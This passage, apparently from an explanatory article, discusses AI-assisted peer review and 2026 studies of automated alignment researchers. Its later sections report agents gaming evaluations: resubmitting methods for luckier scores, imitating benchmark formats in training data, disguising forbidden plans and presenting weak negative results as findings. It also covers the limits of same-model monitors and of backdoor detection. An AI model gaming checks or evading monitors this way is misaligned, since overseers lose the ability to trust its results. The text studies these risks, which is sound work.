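Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals, and approved 84% of the items on the lists. So a model can learn something from a judge no more capable than itself, provided the judge has extra information. But nobody carried out the plans to see whether they worked. The lists came from finished papers, and no finished paper explains how to solve ELK. On an unsolved problem, a plan graded against a list based on earlier work could lose marks for doing something new.

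### What the Alignment Journal plans to do

The Alignment Journal's organisers expect authors and reviewers to use AI and don't want to ban it. They are mainly interested in tools that authors and reviewers couldn't easily set up themselves, with the exception of a system to find mistakes in new submissions, where an editor can quickly check each mistake. If the system proves accurate, the journal may send flagged papers straight back to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems.

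The journal also wants AI to suggest reviewers, especially from neighbouring fields. This task suits current models because it depends on wide knowledge, and an editor can ignore a bad suggestion. A wrong judgement about a paper's central argument would do more harm and take longer to discover.

The organisers may also buy a specialised AI report on each paper, for around $30 each. Reviewers would see it only after filing their own first reports, because people who read another review first tend to anchor on it. If three reviewers all started from the same AI report, they might all miss whatever the AI had missed, so their agreement would be weak evidence. The delay means reviewers may finish their reports before learning about an error they would have liked to discuss, but they can still raise it in the discussion with the authors.

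The journal may later give reviewers private feedback on their draft reviews, as at ICLR. It will publish few enough papers that its editors could check the feedback before reviewers see it. The organisers are also watching a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu (2025) to have an AI system judge disputes between authors and reviewers. They argue that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that following an argument between two informed people is easier still. Their argument relies on Leike's principle and has the same weakness if both sides miss the flaw.

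### Agents with a score to improve

Two studies from 2026 directly tested research produced by AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on small models and building on one another's results.

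The agents tried to improve the scores on three to five benchmarks per fault. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.9 would close 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and tested the best remaining methods on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

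The agents reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to the hidden benchmarks and to larger models. Their best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking and 82% for deception, but only 26% for sycophancy, so a fault can count as "mitigated" while most of it remains.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and then improve them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably reflects some luck as well as the quality of the method.

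Anthropic reports in its summary that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. A chart in the paper compares the agents' best ideas with the average human idea, which may explain the large difference. A fairer test would let people revise their ideas for as many rounds as the agents did.

The result still fits Carlsmith's prediction about work that has a score. So does an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), in which agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one.

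### Agents with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research tasks that had no score. They took the central questions from two NeurIPS submissions that had not been made public. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

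They rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas closely resembled the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

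The agents asked for dozens of AI reviews while they worked on these two papers, and none recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers and kept the same flawed research designs.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. A second test on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar results, so the failures weren't limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, which may do better.

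Opus 4.8 did well in one study and badly in the other. The obvious difference is that only Chen and colleagues gave it a score to improve, but the comparison isn't clean because the software and the standard of success also differed. Improving a benchmark score is much easier than writing a paper good enough for NeurIPS.

### Errors that are hard to see

A benchmark score doesn't depend on how well an agent writes, so it can protect reviewers from a persuasive but mistaken argument. But reviewers can still miss a fault that the benchmark doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare faults may have no benchmark, and that their methods could have harmed abilities they didn't test.

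Without a benchmark, people have to rely on judgement. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which developers check that their AI agents aren't scheming, then use them for alignment research. An agent that isn't scheming can still produce a convincing argument with a mistake in it. Chen and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that such agents could be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement would let their errors through.

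### Too much to read

Kirgis and colleagues object to using conference acceptances as evidence that AI can do research, because AI-produced research is cheap and a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Suppose a conference has a 5% chance of accepting each worthless paper. A developer who submits 20 of them has about a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reviewers would need to know how many papers the developer submitted, as well as which ones were accepted.

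Chen and colleagues' agents tried 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by repeating the experiments. Before testing a method, the agent had to write a short paper explaining it, and nobody could change the paper once the results came in. This prevented agents from inventing a justification afterwards and gave people something shorter to read than the code. The methods became more complicated as the runs went on, so the later ones, which tended to score highest, were probably the hardest to review.

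### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 to check the work of agents based on the same model. The checker caught cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others had imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a flagged attempt.

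The true rate of cheating could be higher. If Opus 4.8 doesn't recognise some trick as cheating, an agent might use it without hesitation and the checker would approve it. Ten more reviews by the same model wouldn't help much, because all ten could miss the trick for the same reason. Many of the agents caught had written down what they intended to do. Chen and colleagues say that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might manipulate the evaluation itself.

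Some of the study's safeguards didn't depend on the model's judgement. For example, the operating system blocked agents from accessing the hidden benchmark, even if they persuaded the checker. Reviewers of conceptual work have fewer protections like this. They can use a model from a different company, but its developers may have trained it on much of the same text, including the same arguments about alignment.

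Carlsmith's idea of planting mistakes would let researchers measure how often an AI reviewer catches certain kinds of errors. If they hid 40 errors in a set of alignment papers and the AI reviewer found 36, they would know that it catches about 90% of errors like those. They could also check whether a second model finds the four the first missed. But they can only plant errors they know how to make. Someone who had never heard of planting a backdoor through random numbers wouldn't include one in the test, so a high score wouldn't show whether the AI reviewer could find it.
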